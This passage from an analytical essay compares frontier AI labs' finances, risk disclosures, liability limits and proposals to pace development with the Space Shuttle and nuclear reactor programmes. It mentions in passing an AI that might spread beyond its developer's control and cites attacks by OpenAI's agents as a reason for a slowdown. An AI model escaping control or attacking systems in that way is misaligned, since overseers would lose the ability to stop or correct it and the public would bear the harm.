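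Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. At that rate, its $800 billion in commitments equals almost 12 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter for another year, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. The company can afford them fairly easily if AI spreads as quickly as it expects, but could struggle if growth slows. NASA made a similar bet on the Space Shuttle's flight rate.

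Anthropic has financial reserves that NASA's shuttle managers lacked. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it and was profitable. It can also use its computers to serve customers while it delays training, so a short pause would not leave them all idle, whereas a grounded shuttle earned nothing.

Anthropic's business plan may limit its freedom more than its bills do. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals. A month later, Amodei called for a legal speed limit on this process. The two positions are compatible if the law applies to every company, because then no rival gains by going faster. If Anthropic slowed down alone for long, investors might object because rivals could overtake it.

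Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The two statements are compatible, because the second depends on people making those choices, but they leave very different impressions. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

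Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in its rival SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The length is not clear evidence of candor, because companies have to disclose dangers to investors and a long list helps protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down both the danger and the sacrifices it would make for safety. However, the company did tell investors that its models' abilities might improve faster than its safety measures, and NASA's managers made no comparable admission about the shuttle.

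### Who would bear the loss

Anthropic faces a shortage of insurance much like the one that worried reactor builders in the 1950s. It told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

A company cannot lose more than it owns, which weakens its reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cause 2,000 of harm, the safeguard prevents 20 of harm on average and is worth buying. But if the company owns only 500, the safeguard saves it only 5 on average, and it will refuse to buy it unless it cares about other people's losses. A legal requirement to adopt the safeguard would change this, but allowing victims to sue for the full 2,000 would not, because the company could not pay.

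Fear of a backlash gives companies another reason to be careful. Anthropic warned that a serious accident involving any frontier lab could damage the entire industry and bring sweeping regulation. Edward Teller had a similar worry about reactors. Each lab therefore benefits when its rivals are careful, and may want strict rules for all labs even if it would not adopt them alone.

Anthropic's June framework would let federal law override state law only on the safety matters it covers, leaving states free to regulate areas such as child safety and consumer protection. A federal law that overrode state rules more broadly could leave people with fewer protections than they have now.

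In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti complains that the company wrote at length about threats to its shareholders but said little about harm to everyone else. He wants a second kind of prospectus that covers public risks. Unlike shareholders, most people who could suffer from a catastrophic failure never had the chance to refuse the risk. Some people inside the company share this concern. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives".

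### Calls for restraint

More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reason was partly hopeful. The statement opens by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this outcome "is not guaranteed" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

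OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. That was easier than agreeing to a particular limit, because the employees did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". By contrast, the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 named the experiments they would stop. The letter's request was still reasonable, because governments must prepare before they can verify a slowdown or coordinate one between rival countries.

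Amodei's more concrete November proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic will also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This goes somewhat further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace development on its own.

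Anthropic's shares, first sold at $83, rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the plan as a serious sacrifice. They may have thought caution was good for business, or agreed with critics that the delays were too short to matter.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Critics often object that the proposals would protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. The charge is plausible for testing and paperwork, because a large company can spread those costs over far more customers than a new one. It is less convincing for a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, since the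 company with the best model would have to wait first.

The proposal could be both useful and self-interested. Airline leaders in the 1920s also stood to gain from federal rules, and passengers still benefited. The charge of self-interest would matter less if Congress let an independent agency set the tests and exempted small developers whose models are not dangerous.

### How the labs differ from the earlier programs

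A frontier lab has a stronger version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because the people who judge a model's safety work for the company that profits from it. After 1957, the Commission had to hold public hearings on reactor applications. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release GPT-6 Astra, and nobody could appeal the decision.

The labs' leaders also describe much worse dangers. Amodei has said there is at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will destroy humanity, and no head of the nuclear program publicly gave such odds for that program.

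An official who gave such odds for a reactor would probably have stopped building it. Amodei's defense is that AI would be more dangerous without Anthropic, but nobody can measure how much more dangerous. Earlier officials also used foreign rivals to justify haste, whereas Amodei hopes to make his rivals more careful.

Events also move much faster now. Ten weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1, whereas the Commission's hearings on emergency cooling lasted a year and a half. Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, less than five months after version 3.0. Quick revisions let a lab respond to new evidence, but outsiders may still be studying one version when the next replaces it.

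NASA could ground the shuttle after an accident, and regulators could shut down reactors. A lab can withdraw a model from its customers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy, and it might be unable to stop an AI that had spread beyond its control. This risk is a strong reason to test for longer, based on the earlier calculation for program-ending accidents. It is a weaker reason for any one company to wait alone if it expects a rival to cause the same accident.

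### Separating the essays from competition

Anthropic said it dropped the pause commitment because of competition. It did not argue that a pause would delay cures for disease. A company whose leader had never written a hopeful essay might have done the same. But competition does not explain why Anthropic thought the world would be less safe if the company fell behind. That view depends on a belief that Anthropic has a special role, and Amodei's essays also express this belief.

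The essays would not have helped anyone predict which lab would slow down first. Altman wrote more hopefully than Amodei and said less about danger. Yet OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach and found that its next model might be unusually dangerous. Amodei called for a slowdown the following month, citing attacks by OpenAI's agents. Both men seem to have responded more to recent incidents than to the futures they had described.

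The effects are harder to separate where money is involved. Investors gave Anthropic $141 billion because they expected AI to become enormously valuable, and hopeful essays may have encouraged that expectation. Much of the money came during a race in which every leading lab needed more computers. A rival with the same contracts but no published vision would owe the same payments.

Harold Vance directly connected the promise to the decision when he defended the 1956 breeder permit, but no lab executive is publicly known to have refused a safety test because it would delay the cures or abundance promised in the essays. If any did, the evidence is probably in private messages and meeting notes that only a court or an official investigation could obtain.
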